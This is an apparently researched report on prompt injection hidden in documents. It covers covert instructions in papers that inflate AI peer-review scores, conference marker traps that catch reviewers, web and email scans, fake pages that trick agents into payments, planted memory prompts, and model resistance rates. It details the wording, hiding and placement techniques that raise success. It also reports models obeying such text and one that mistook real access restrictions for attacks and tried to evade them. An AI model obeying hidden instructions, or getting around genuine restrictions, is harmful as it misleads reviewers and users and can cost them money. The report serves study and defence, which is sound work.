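The first tests gave mixed results. In *Publish to Perish* (August 2025), Collu, Salviati and colleagues hid one of the prompts from arXiv in two papers that a conference had rejected. They asked GPT-4o to review each paper five times with the prompt and five times without it. The average rating rose from 8.3 to 8.7 out of 10 for one paper and stayed at 8 for the other. GPT-4o still listed weaknesses, although the prompt told it not to. It rated the rejected papers so highly without the prompt that their scores had little room to rise. The researchers' own prompts, which included tags designed to catch the model's attention, generally worked.

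Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Give a Positive Review Only*, ran a larger test of the real prompts. They randomly chose 100 ICLR 2025 conference submissions, hid one prompt of each type at the bottom of the last page, and had five models review every version three times. The table shows the models' average ratings out of 10. Human reviewers had given the same papers an average of 5.12.

| Model | No prompt | Positive review | Acceptance | Combined | Detailed outline |
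|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.03 | 6.92 | 7.07 | 8.94 | 7.71 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7.06 | 7.73 | 7.99 | 9.86 | 8.45 |
| GPT-5 | 5.73 | 5.78 | 6.55 | 5.93 | 6.97 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.38 | 7.58 | 7.17 | 7.84 | 7.19 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6.07 | 8.45 | 6.96 | 9.61 | 9.05 |

The combined prompt raised DeepSeek-V3's score almost to the maximum but barely affected GPT-5's, which responded most to the detailed outline. Zhou and colleagues then let an attacking model read each review and rewrite the prompt, for up to three rounds. When they started from the combined prompt, scores rose above 9.8 for three of the five models but reached only 6.99 for GPT-5.

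A medical experiment from May 2025 suggests that hidden text can keep AI reviewers from noticing a paper's errors as well as raise its score. *Invisible Text Injection* (2025) tested every combination of three models, three ways of asking for a review and four versions of a manuscript, each with and without hidden text. The hidden text raised the share of reviews recommending acceptance to nearly 100% and made the models worse at detecting scientific flaws. Tomorrow's Publisher reports that stricter instructions to the models did not consistently help.

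In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (May 2026), Li, Xiong and colleagues tested more models, 12 in all, on 898 papers from three machine-learning conferences. They altered a font so that a line at the top of each paper looked like a copyright notice but came out of the extractor as the best-known of the 2025 prompts. Among papers that a model had originally scored below 8 out of 10, they counted how many scored higher with the prompt. The table gives the results for seven of the models.

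| Model | NeurIPS 2022 | ICLR 2023 | ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 96.4% | 91.9% | 25.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.1% | 76.0% | 74.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2% | 73.3% | 74.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 78.6% | 73.6% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 78.4% | 52.6% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.0% | 8.0% | 7.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.0% | 13.3% | 8.8% |

With the Gemini models, between 63% and 71% of the low-scoring papers rose to a score of 8 or above, which Li, Xiong and colleagues treat as good enough for acceptance. With GPT-5.4, the share was never above 5%.

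Some of the small score increases for GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 may be due to chance. Papers picked for their low scores tend to score slightly higher when reviewed again, and Li, Xiong and colleagues report how many scores rose but not how many fell. They also found that Claude Haiku 4.5 listed fewer weaknesses in 39% of cases with the prompt, which they interpret as a softer review. This could also be chance, since the number of weaknesses may vary from one run to the next.

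Torrielli and colleagues at the University of Turin ran the largest of these experiments, published in *Scientometrics* in July 2026. According to Search Engine Journal, they tested ChatGPT and Gemini on 100 real papers with five kinds of hidden instruction in three positions, repeated each run five times, and collected 42,000 outputs. Instructions to write a positive review, to refuse to review the paper, or to send the reviewer to an outside website each succeeded more than 98% of the time on both systems. An instruction to insert look-alike Cyrillic letters, which would reveal that a chatbot had written the text, succeeded 94% of the time on ChatGPT and 88% on Gemini.

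The refusals, redirections and Cyrillic letters are the most convincing part of this result, because a chatbot is unlikely to produce them without a hidden prompt. A positive review is weaker evidence, since GPT-4o gave rejected papers an 8 without one. Torrielli, Locci and colleagues (2026) reported lower overall rates of 78% for ChatGPT and 86% for Gemini in an earlier version with 5,600 trials, *How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer*.

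### Why the results differ

ChatGPT followed hidden instructions almost every time in the Turin study, but GPT-5.4 mostly ignored one in the benchmark. Wording is a likely reason. Li, Xiong and colleagues used a blunt command that had been in the news for most of a year. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Peer Review* (Torrielli, 2025) describes phrasing the instructions as internal notes or formal system directives so that they would not look like an attack. Separating the effect of the wording from that of the model would require testing both kinds of instruction on the same model version.

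Li, Xiong and colleagues did compare wordings on Gemini 3 Flash, using about 80 low-scoring papers:

- A request for a positive review with a score of 10 raised every paper's score.
- A plain request for a positive review raised 85% of them.
- The same request raised only 73% when it began with a command to ignore previous instructions, so the most notorious part of the prompt made it weaker.
- A request not to mention negatives raised 37%.

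Repeating a prompt up to nine times did not make it more effective, but adding tags can. Collu and colleagues found that success on a given model depended heavily on using tags that suited that model. This fits the finding by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell that models treat text according to what it resembles rather than where it came from.

The university newspaper Cursor found a similar sensitivity to wording. Its article *Hidden AI prompt in academic papers proves effective* reports that ChatGPT recognised one of the arXiv manuscripts as a paper in the news for its hidden prompt, and called the prompt a serious breach of integrity. After the newspaper slightly reworded the prompt, ChatGPT gave a far more enthusiastic assessment of the paper. Its first answer may therefore have depended more on the publicity than on any ability to detect such prompts.

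Studies disagree about where in a paper a hidden prompt works best. In the Turin preprint, instructions at the beginning worked better than those at the end, by about 14 percentage points on ChatGPT and 10 on Gemini. When Li, Xiong and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash, a prompt at the bottom of the paper raised 91% of scores, compared with 73% at the top and 58% in the middle. Position also mattered in grading tests by Wanjura and colleagues, where long instructions affected Gemini 3 Pro when placed at the beginning or middle of longer papers.

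The software that reads the PDF may explain some of this. Torrielli and colleagues uploaded papers to the chatbots' websites, as a reviewer would, while Li, Xiong and colleagues used the models through APIs. According to Ma, Su and colleagues (2026) in *IntraGuard*, a typical chatbot cuts off the end of a long document, strips out repeated headers and watermarks, and then may retrieve only the chunks that seem relevant to the request. An instruction on the last page of a long paper might therefore never reach the model.

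The effect of a hidden prompt also depends on what the reviewer asks for. When Lin explicitly asked for a negative review or critical comments, the hidden prompts had no effect on the output. The experiments mostly imitate a reviewer who asks for an ordinary balanced review, which a hidden instruction can influence more easily.

An author may be able to raise an AI reviewer's score without hiding anything. Gal (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, reworded papers' abstracts without changing the science. The strongest version of this attack succeeded about 38% of the time and raised the average score by 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 with GPT-5.4 mini. It took about five minutes and cost about $1 per paper. In the benchmark, the hidden command had not raised any low-scoring paper to an 8 with GPT-5.4 mini. A model that resists hidden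 commands may therefore still score papers unfairly, and an editor could hardly object to a rewritten abstract.

### ICML uses hidden text to catch reviewers

ICML, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, let reviewers say in advance how they wanted to work in 2026. Under Policy A they could not use LLMs at all, and under Policy B they could use them to understand papers and polish their reviews. The conference assigned Policy A only to people who had chosen it or had said they would accept either. To find out who broke the promise, the organisers put hidden instructions in the PDF of every submission. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, explain the method:

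1. Build a dictionary of 170,000 phrases.
2. Draw two of them at random for each paper.
3. Hide an instruction in the paper's PDF telling an LLM to include both phrases in its review.
4. Search the submitted reviews for each paper's two phrases, and have a person check every match.

A dictionary of that size contains 170,000 × 169,999 / 2, or about 14.4 billion, different pairs, so the chance of drawing any particular pair is below one in ten billion. A false match is somewhat more likely, because a review can contain several dictionary phrases. If an honest review contains seven, they form 21 pairs, and the chance that the organisers drew one of those pairs for that paper is 21 in 14.4 billion, or about one in 690 million. At that rate, the chance of even one false match across the conference's roughly 80,000 reviews would be about 0.0001.

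The figure of seven phrases is invented, but Agarwal and colleagues calculated the same rate for the real reviews. They put the probability of wrongly flagging even one Policy A review, known as the family-wise error rate, at 0.0001. The organisers drew the phrases at random, so people who naturally write like a chatbot are no more likely to be flagged by chance. That isn't guaranteed with programs that guess from style whether an AI wrote a text. The calculation covers only coincidental matches. A reviewer who found the hidden instruction and quoted it would also produce a match, so a person checked every match.

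The organisers flagged 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use LLMs. They deleted those reviews and removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because more than half of their reviews were flagged. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 were reviewing as a condition of submitting their own work, and the conference rejected the 497 papers attached to them, about 2% of all submissions. Agarwal and colleagues stress that they were judging only the broken agreement, not the quality of the flagged reviews.

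The real number of violations was probably higher. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time, so some uploads would have left no trace. Reviewers could also rewrite the chatbot's text or remove the instruction, and the method was publicly known for almost the whole review period. Agarwal and colleagues say the method may catch only the most careless cases, in which someone uploads the PDF and pastes the answer straight into the review form.

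Ma and colleagues designed IntraGuard to make such instructions harder to remove. Earlier methods add the hidden text to a PDF as a separate object, which a cleaning program can find and delete. IntraGuard places it among the drawing commands for the paper's real text, without changing how the page looks. One mode makes a chatbot refuse or warn the reviewer, and the other makes it include a marker phrase in its output, as at ICML. Across 17,844 cases, 12 journals and conferences and seven chatbot set-ups, the first mode succeeded 76% of the time and the second 84%. A refusal prevents the misuse, so the reviewer avoids punishment, but it also reveals that the file contains hidden text that could be removed.

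### The dispute at NeurIPS

NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, tried a similar approach in mid-2026. It forbids reviewers to upload papers to chatbots because this breaches confidentiality, and its organisers hid instructions in the papers that would make a chatbot use telltale phrases such as "The claims of the paper". This time, reviewers noticed the hidden instructions. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, sometimes converts PDFs to Word documents when he reviews, and the conversion made some of the prompts visible.

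Auer assumed that the authors had planted the text and recommended rejecting the first paper, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). He withdrew the accusation after he found a prompt in a second paper and read a Reddit discussion about the prompts. He worries that other reviewers may have rejected papers for the same reason. The NeurIPS committee said it was telling reviewers who reported the prompts not to penalise the papers, but this doesn't help authors whose reviewers didn't report them.

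Auer also objects in principle, writing that a trap which presumes bad faith "corrodes the relationship the whole system depends on". He would rather discuss how reviewers should use AI than forbid it. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed. She calls hidden prompts a "poor mechanism" that may filter out some bad reviews but doesn't address the larger problems of peer review. She thinks reviewers get too much of the blame because they are the visible point of failure.

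Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort and shared its method with NeurIPS, replies that the approach is "viable and feasible" and has already identified hundreds of reviewers who broke the rules. He says researchers gave it "overwhelming support" because they were tired of people pasting in AI reviews without making any effort.

Shah's case is strong for ICML, where the flagged reviewers had accepted a ban and each paper had its own random pair of phrases. It is harder to judge for NeurIPS, whose committee says it can't discuss the prompts in detail without making them less effective. If the prompts that Atito found used the same phrases in every paper, ICML's error rate would not apply, because an honest reviewer could easily write "the claims of the paper". Honest authors can also come under suspicion for text they did not write, as Auer's first mistake suggests, and the error rate doesn't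 measure that harm.

### Cheating author or conference?

Auer's mistake was reasonable, because nothing in the PDF could prove who had added the text. Authors and organisers both handle the file before the reviewer does, and either can insert white type or alter a font. The wording is a partial clue, since organisers have no reason to request praise and authors gain nothing directly from a marker phrase. But Collu and colleagues describe authors who might hide a marker to prove that a reviewer used AI, or an instruction that makes the chatbot refuse so that the reviewer stops using it. IntraGuard's two modes do the same things for a committee, so identical text could come from authors or organisers.

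Proving who added a hidden prompt requires evidence from outside the file. Atito could tell that NeurIPS had added the prompt to her paper because she knew what she had submitted. The organisers can make the same comparison for any paper because they hold the authors' uploads. Reviewers and their chatbots cannot, because they have only the altered copy.

Torrielli argues that the two uses can't be separated technically, since a model that reliably follows a conference's hidden marker will reliably follow an author's hidden request too. Both do reach the model through the same channel, but models don't obey all hidden requests equally. In the Turin preprint, ChatGPT inserted the marker 90% of the time but followed an instruction to write a harsh review only 53% of the time. A model might therefore learn to refuse requests that change its verdict while still following ones that look harmless.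 This would suit conferences for now, but a stranger's document could still insert words into the user's text.

A stricter model would follow neither the author's hidden instructions nor the conference's. The model's user is the reviewer, and an instruction inside the manuscript has no authority over the reviewer's request, even if the conference has authority over the reviewer. The model could still report the hidden text. At a conference that permits AI, this would alert an honest reviewer to a cheating author's prompt, but it would also alert a reviewer who was breaking the rules to the conference's marker in time to remove it.

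## How common is hidden content aimed at AI on the web and in email, and what is it for?

Prompts aimed at AI systems are rare on the public web. A search of 1.2 billion web addresses found them on about eight pages per million. Most were hidden from visitors. Website operators placed most of them on their own sites, often to disrupt or deter the programs that collect web pages for AI companies. Hidden text is more common in email, but the largest campaigns on record used it to get past spam filters, not to instruct AI assistants.

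### A search of 1.2 billion addresses

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Soheil Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 collection of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They gathered phrases typical of prompt injection, such as commands to ignore previous instructions, from earlier research and news reports, then swapped in synonyms to expand the list to 3,963 search phrases.

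The phrases turned up 27,860 times. Because a tutorial about prompt injection can contain the same phrases as an attack, two reviewers checked the matches, handling similar ones as a group. They confirmed that 12,075, fewer than half, were real instructions to an AI system. These were on about 9,680 pages across 285 hosts (roughly, websites).

Common Crawl can miss servers that no other page links to, so Khodayari and colleagues also used Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines. They found another 3,312 prompts on 1,757 more hosts. These extra cases can't show how common such prompts are, because the researchers searched the two services only for pages that matched their phrases. They are still useful as examples of what the prompts look like, and the figures below cover all 15,387 prompts unless otherwise noted.

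Much of the text is copied, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of the prompts. The most common template, a request for random numbers, appears 3,504 times. Another, a request to repeat a fixed piece of text indefinitely, appears on 1,018 hosts, half the total. Site operators wrote 78% of the prompts. Another 20% were in material that businesses post on a larger platform, such as job advertisements, and only 1.4% were in comments and other user posts. The data therefore contain few cases of a stranger planting a prompt on someone else's page.

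### Where the prompts are and how long they stay

About 70% of the prompts were in places that a browser never displays as part of the page.

| Place | Prompts |
|---|---|
| HTTP headers | 7,887 |
| Structured data | 1,996 |
| Comments in the code | 675 |
| Metadata, such as description tags | 221 |
| Ordinary page elements | 4,608 |

A server sends HTTP headers before the page, normally to tell the browser things like the file type. Operators added their own headers, with names like "X-AI". Structured data is a machine-readable summary of the page that many sites supply for search engines.

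A prompt in an ordinary page element could be visible, so the researchers loaded those pages in January 2026 to check. Of the prompts still there, 2,703 (92%) were hidden, often by several techniques at once, and 236 were visible. Another 1,583 had disappeared, and the pages with the remaining 86 did not load.

| Hiding technique | Prompts |
|---|---|
| Text colour close to the background | 2,397 |
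| Another element covering the text | 1,860 |
| Text outside the visible part of the window | 1,802 |
| Tiny type | 1,358 |
| Element no more than a pixel wide or high | 851 |
| Styled not to display | 281 |
| Clipped or masked | 108 |
| Placed behind other layers | 29 |
| Fully transparent | 20 |
| Moved far off the page | 20 |

The first row probably includes some text that a visitor could read, because the researchers counted any text with a contrast ratio below 4.5 to 1. That is the usual accessibility minimum for body text, and medium grey on white can fall below it.

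Among the Common Crawl pages with an older copy in the Internet Archive, 93% already had a prompt three months earlier, 77% six months earlier and 66% a year earlier. Many prompts evidently stay up for a long time, but these figures cover only pages that still had a prompt in October 2025, so they leave out every prompt removed by then. Prompts looked less durable in the January check, when about a third of those in page elements had gone, in some cases because a job listing had closed or a form had changed.

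### What the prompts ask for

Khodayari and colleagues grouped the prompts by meaning and labelled each group by hand. A prompt could have more than one aim, so the counts for each aim add up to more than the total number of prompts.

| Aim | Prompts | Typical request |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | Return random numbers or endless text |
| Protect content or personal data | 4,093 | Do not train on this page |
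| Reveal that the visitor is an AI | 3,096 | Include a certain phrase in the reply |
| Replace the task, purpose unclear | 2,632 | Ignore the instructions and do something else |
| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 | Give a positive review |
| Steal information | 13 | Disclose the system prompt or secret keys |

The first two aims often go together. An operator who doesn't want AI companies to train on a site may try to fill their data with nonsense. The ICML organisers pursued the third aim with their marker phrases, and some employers now do the same to catch applicants who leave the application to an agent. The more alarming requests are uncommon, and only 157 prompts contained commands of the kind that delete files or database tables.

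Promotion is also less widespread than the count suggests, because 542 of the promotional prompts came from just two hosts. These were instructions for the AI to cite the page as an authority. Another 48 promoted a job candidate, as hidden text in résumés does.

The researchers then tested whether the prompts work. They picked 100 different prompts and had 13 models summarise the pages that contained them, giving each model every page in four formats. The models followed the prompts in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%.

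| Format | Model obeyed | No usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Outline of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Raw server response, with headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Plain text was the riskiest format, probably because it lacks the markup that would show a model the prompt had been hidden. Models with up to 8 billion parameters followed hidden prompts in plain text 8% of the time. Their rates for HTML and raw responses are misleadingly low because many of those inputs were too long for the smaller models to process. The two closed models, one of them GPT-5.4, followed hidden prompts in 5 of 800 runs across all formats. In six runs, a model pointed out the prompt but still followed it, for example by switching to German.

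Hidden instructions are most often placed in headers, where they are least likely to work. Of the four formats, only the raw response includes headers, and models given that format almost never obeyed the instructions.

### Google's scan

Google published a similar study in April 2026, *AI threats in the wild* by Thomas Brunner, Yu-Han Liu and Moni Pande. They also searched Common Crawl, whose monthly snapshots hold 2–3 billion pages, for well-known injection phrases. Most of the initial matches were harmless text about prompt injection, such as research papers and security articles, so they used Gemini to assess the intent of each match and whether it fitted the rest of the page. People then reviewed the results.

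The reports describe categories of hidden prompts but give no counts. Some are pranks, such as one in SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low* that tells the assistant to tweet like a baby bird. Others ask an AI to add useful context to its summary, recommend the site's owner over competitors, or go away. One prompt meant to deter AI leads it to a second page that never stops loading. Malicious prompts tell the AI to send passwords and other data to an email address, or to delete every file on the user's machine.

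The Google researchers thought the malicious prompts were unsophisticated. Most seemed to come from individuals running experiments or playing pranks, and few used the data-theft methods that security researchers had published in 2025. However, they found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025, which they take as a sign of growing interest. Without the underlying counts, we can't tell how many additional cases that represents.

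Both studies found that attempts to steal data are few and crude. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because they searched the same archive for similar phrases. The low sophistication may partly reflect this search method, since people who copy famous phrases are likely to be beginners, and capable attackers have good reason to avoid wording that filters check for.

### What the scans miss, and what a count can show

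Common Crawl skips sites that require a login or refuse crawlers, including most social media. It stores pages as its own crawler received them, so it would miss a prompt that a site shows only to AI agents. The search by Khodayari and colleagues also misses text in images and most prompts in languages other than English. They note that *Fooling AI Agents*, a report by Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes disguised and dynamically loaded prompts on live sites but doesn't estimate how common they are.

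Neither scan can detect poisoning that contains no instruction. Both would miss a page with an invented hotel ranking or a web version of Li's spreadsheet. This matters most for commercial manipulation, where Caville and colleagues found visible false claims more effective than the commands that the scans count.

The number of prompts also doesn't measure harm, because a prompt hurts someone only if an AI application fetches the page, the extractor passes the prompt on, the model follows it, and following it does damage. Suppose an agent reads pages at random and follows 3.9% of the prompts it encounters, the rate for plain text. If eight pages per million contain prompts, the agent would follow about one prompt per three million pages, and that prompt would most likely be a request for nonsense.

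Agents find pages through search results rather than at random, however, and an attacker can raise a page's ranking for a particular question. One highly ranked page can do more damage than thousands of headers containing requests for random numbers. The fake OpenClaw page, which infected a real user's computer, would not have appeared in either count because it contained no hidden content.

### Pages that ask agents to pay

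In July 2026 the security company Zscaler described two cases of this kind of targeting in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. The first was a page posing as the documentation for a Python library, filled with keywords so that it would rank highly in searches for help installing the library. Text far off the screen told AI agents that they could fix an error by buying a $3 developer licence. The page's structured data repeated the claim and supplied a payment link. The page also had code for sending a small amount of the cryptocurrency ether to a fixed wallet, after which it displayed a fake key. Human visitors saw the same payment options, so the scam could also catch developers. Zscaler traced ten GitHub code repositories to the same operator, each linked to a similar site.

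To see whether the trick worked, Zscaler built an agent that could browse and pay, gave it no spending limit, and ran it with 26 models in a sandbox without real money. The agent paid with four of the models: two Llama models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash.

The second site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Its hidden text instructed models to treat the imitation as the official site and rank it first. All 26 models rejected the fake when the genuine site was among the pages. GPT-5.4 accepted it when the agent had other web sources but not the genuine site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it saw only the fake page.

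Zscaler calls these results "measurable real-world impact", but they come from its own sandbox. The closest evidence of a real victim is that the wallet had received payments, but these were larger than the page asked for, and Zscaler suspects that they came from earlier scams. *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database, says the campaigns resulted in financial losses, although Zscaler's report doesn't identify any agent that lost its owner money.

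### Hidden text in email

Spammers hid text in emails long before AI assistants existed. Cisco Talos, the research arm of the networking company Cisco, analysed messages for more than a year and found hidden content far more often in spam and other malicious email than in legitimate mail. The usual purpose is to confuse a filter. A scam padded with harmless text that the recipient can't see can look innocent to a program that reads the source code. *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026), by the security company Barracuda, counts more than a million such phishing emails since April 2026 and warns that the padding can also mislead filters that use AI.

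A search by Microsoft (2026) for instructions written in Unicode's invisible Tags characters shows how easily someone could mistake hidden characters in email for an attack on AI assistants. The first detector kept flagging ordinary emails that contained the flag emoji of England, Scotland or Wales, which use the same characters. Even with the flags excluded, hits jumped from about 21,000 on February 8, 2026 to more than 1.3 million the next day, and later peaked at 2.37 million.

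The sampled messages contained no instructions. The sender, who was advertising business loans, had put a single invisible Tags character inside words such as "funding" so that a filter searching for the word would not find it. Counting every message with Tags characters as an attack on AI would therefore have overstated the number of attacks by millions. The campaign ran on weekdays for about three months. Microsoft reports that its other checks, such as the sender's reputation, caught over 99% of the messages without relying on the invisible characters.

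Some emails contain real instructions to AI assistants. Barracuda's *How attackers poison AI tools and defenses* (2025) reported prompts hidden in harmless-looking messages in July 2025, and in October 2026 the company described a phishing email targeting both the recipient and their AI assistant. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, the email looked like internal correspondence and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past the filters. It had a password-protected attachment, with the password in the message, and a hidden prompt that could make the assistant's inbox summary present the email as genuine or urgent. A recipient who had ignored the email might then go back and open it.

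In another of Barracuda's examples, an invoice email contained an instruction for the assistant to add an urgent task to its summary telling the reader to change a supplier's payment details. An employee who made the change would send the next payment to the attacker.

Mascellino notes that Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and the reported consequences are potential harms rather than actual losses. Arntz (2026), in *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant*, adds that the hidden text reaches the model only if the assistant's software extracts it. In Saxton's council page test, that depended on where the text was hidden.

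### Companies that want to be remembered

Legitimate businesses are also trying to influence AI answers. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported on "Summarize with AI" buttons, which many websites now place beside their articles. Clicking one opens the visitor's AI assistant with a request already filled in. Some of these requests also include instructions to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future conversations. If the assistant has a memory and complies, the preference can influence answers weeks later.

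Over 60 days, Microsoft examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this type from 31 legitimate companies, including finance and health businesses and one security vendor. Some of the prompts put a full sales pitch into the assistant's memory. Free tools generate the buttons, and their makers advertise them as a way to get AI to cite a site more often.

It is less clear whether the prompts work. Microsoft found that their effect varied between assistants and over time, and it could no longer reproduce some behaviour reported in its own Copilot. Its report gives hypothetical examples of a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong supplier and a small business ruined by cryptocurrency advice, but it does not identify a real user who made a worse decision because of a planted memory.

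Unlike a poisoned page, the buttons put the company's words in the user's own message box. The user may well see them there, though few people would stop to read a request they believe they have just made. Training a model to ignore orders in web pages would not help, because the assistant receives this order as a message from its user, with the user's authority.

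## How well do current models resist instructions hidden in what they read?

The strongest models now refuse nearly all the instructions that testers hide in web pages, emails and files, but a persistent attacker can still get through. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, resisted 99.79% of the attacks in OpenAI's own test. In an outside test that allowed 15 attempts, the chance that at least one would succeed was 8.5%.

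### Training a model to rank instructions

Much of this resistance comes from a training method that OpenAI researchers proposed in the 2024 paper *The Instruction Hierarchy*. They used examples to teach models to rank the system prompt above the user's messages, and both above material from tools. When a user's request fits the developer's instructions, such as asking a shopping assistant to reply in Spanish, the model learns to comply. When a lower-ranked instruction conflicts with a higher-ranked one, the model learns to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. A model reading a poisoned web page is therefore trained to give the answer it would have given if the page were clean.

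People can't write enough attacks by hand to train a model this way, so developers have automated the work. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that learned to attack other models through self-play, in which a system practises against an opponent that is also improving. OpenAI trains new models on these attacks, along with legitimate tasks so that the models remain useful. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a similar approach at Google, where a set of attacks that adapt to the model runs continuously against each version of Gemini.

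Models can be too wary of injected instructions. A Chinese news report by 鲍, *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, relays OpenAI's observation that its models sometimes mistook restrictions they were supposed to respect in a test for prompt injection. A model that mistakes a genuine "access denied" message for an attack may try to get around it.

### Classifiers and Google's layered defence

Developers also use classifiers, separate models that estimate how likely incoming text is to contain an attack. If the estimate is above a chosen threshold, the application can block the text before the main model uses it. According to Google's *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection*, Gemini may then show a warning, leave out the suspicious part, or decline to use any of the content. One malicious email can therefore prevent Gemini from summarizing several others.

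Setting a classifier's threshold is difficult because attacks are rare. Khodayari and colleagues found prompts on about eight web pages per million. A classifier that caught all eight but wrongly flagged 0.1% of clean pages would raise about 1,000 false alarms per million pages, so more than 99% of its alarms would be false. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. The tradeoff is better where attacks are more common, such as in a spam-filled inbox.

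Google combines classifiers with other defences in Workspace, its office suite, which includes Gmail and Docs. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, describes four layers:

- Fixed rules, which can require the user to confirm an action, clean up links, or restrict which tools an agent may use one after another. Staff can change these rules faster than they can retrain a model, so they use them against new attacks first.
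- Classifiers trained on examples of attacks.
- Defences that use language models, which staff improve by rewriting the models' instructions.
- The resistance that Gemini itself has learned in training.

All four draw on one catalogue of known attacks. Google collects these from its own testers, automated attackers, outside researchers it pays, and attacks published elsewhere. Staff reproduce each attack, and a system called Simula generates variants of it. Google trains the classifiers on some variants and tests them on others. To measure what a new defence adds, it simulates attacks on Gmail, Docs and other apps with and without the defence.

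This is a sensible way to find out which layers work, but Gavish doesn't publish the results. Gavish reports that training Gemini reduced the success rate of attacks, but doesn't give the rates before and after. Gavish also calls indirect injection "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on."

### What developers and outside testers report

The most detailed figures come from system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results from GPT-Red's automated attacks, which use malicious instructions in third-party content meant to divert an agent from the user's request. OpenAI also trains its models with GPT-Red, so the test may resemble the training more closely than a real attack would.

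The security company Gray Swan provided a more independent test. It runs public contests in which people try to hijack AI agents, and it selected 1,810 attacks from contests held in early 2026. The agents wrote code, called tools or operated a computer. An attack succeeded if it made the agent do something harmful, such as stealing or destroying data or making an unauthorised payment. Gray Swan tested Astra with its safeguards on.

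Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, summarises the coding results in Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, published in June. The attackers adapted their attacks and had 200 attempts at each scenario. VentureBeat reports on Claude Opus 4.6, from February, which Anthropic tested both as a coding agent and as an agent that operates programs through the screen.

| Model | What the attackers targeted | Attempts | Attack success rate |
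|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Agents reading third-party content (GPT-Red) | Average per query | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Sol | The same | Average per query | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Luna | The same | Average per query | 4.20% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Coding, tool and computer agents (Gray Swan) | 15 | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | The same | 15 | 27.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding agent, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
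| Claude Opus 4.8 | The same | 200 per scenario | 2.09% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding agent | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Screen-using agent, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Screen-using agent, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |

The table can't be used to rank the companies, because they used different attacks and counted attempts differently. Even one company's models can't safely be compared across system cards, because the tests change. Opus 4.6 scored 0% on coding and the later Opus 4.8 scored 2.09%, probably because Anthropic had made the test harder, not because the newer model was weaker. OpenAI dropped two older injection tests because recent models scored nearly perfectly on them.

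Comparisons between models on the same test are more informative, and they show progress. Gray Swan's attacks succeeded less than a third as often on Astra as on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a simulated message board that urged agents to act improperly, for instance by disclosing private information, and revised it repeatedly to make agents more likely to misbehave. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the board's instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5, had the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection.

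But many people don't use the strongest model. ChatGPT's free version runs on GPT-6 Luna, which the GPT-Red attacks hijacked 20 times as often as Astra. Astra resisted 99.99% of direct attacks, in which a user tries to override the developer, but failed about 20 times as often when the instructions came from third-party content. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a similar gap for the previous generation.

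The available evidence on Google's Gemini 4 comes from PromptArmor, a security vendor. Its *FrontierBreach* benchmark gives agents long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, and checks whether an attacker can steal data or tamper with a system. PromptArmor says it is the only known benchmark to have had any success against Gemini 4 Carbon. If so, the model resists the attacks in other published benchmarks well, but PromptArmor sells protection and so has a reason to promote its own attacks.

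Since these tests, Anthropic has released Fable 5.2 and OpenAI has released GPT-6.2 Astra, but newer models are not always more resistant. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that OpenAI saw these models' resistance to jailbreaks, which are users' attempts to get forbidden help, decline and adjusted the models in response. Jailbreaks differ from hidden instructions, but developers rely on similar training against both.

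### Why the number of attempts matters

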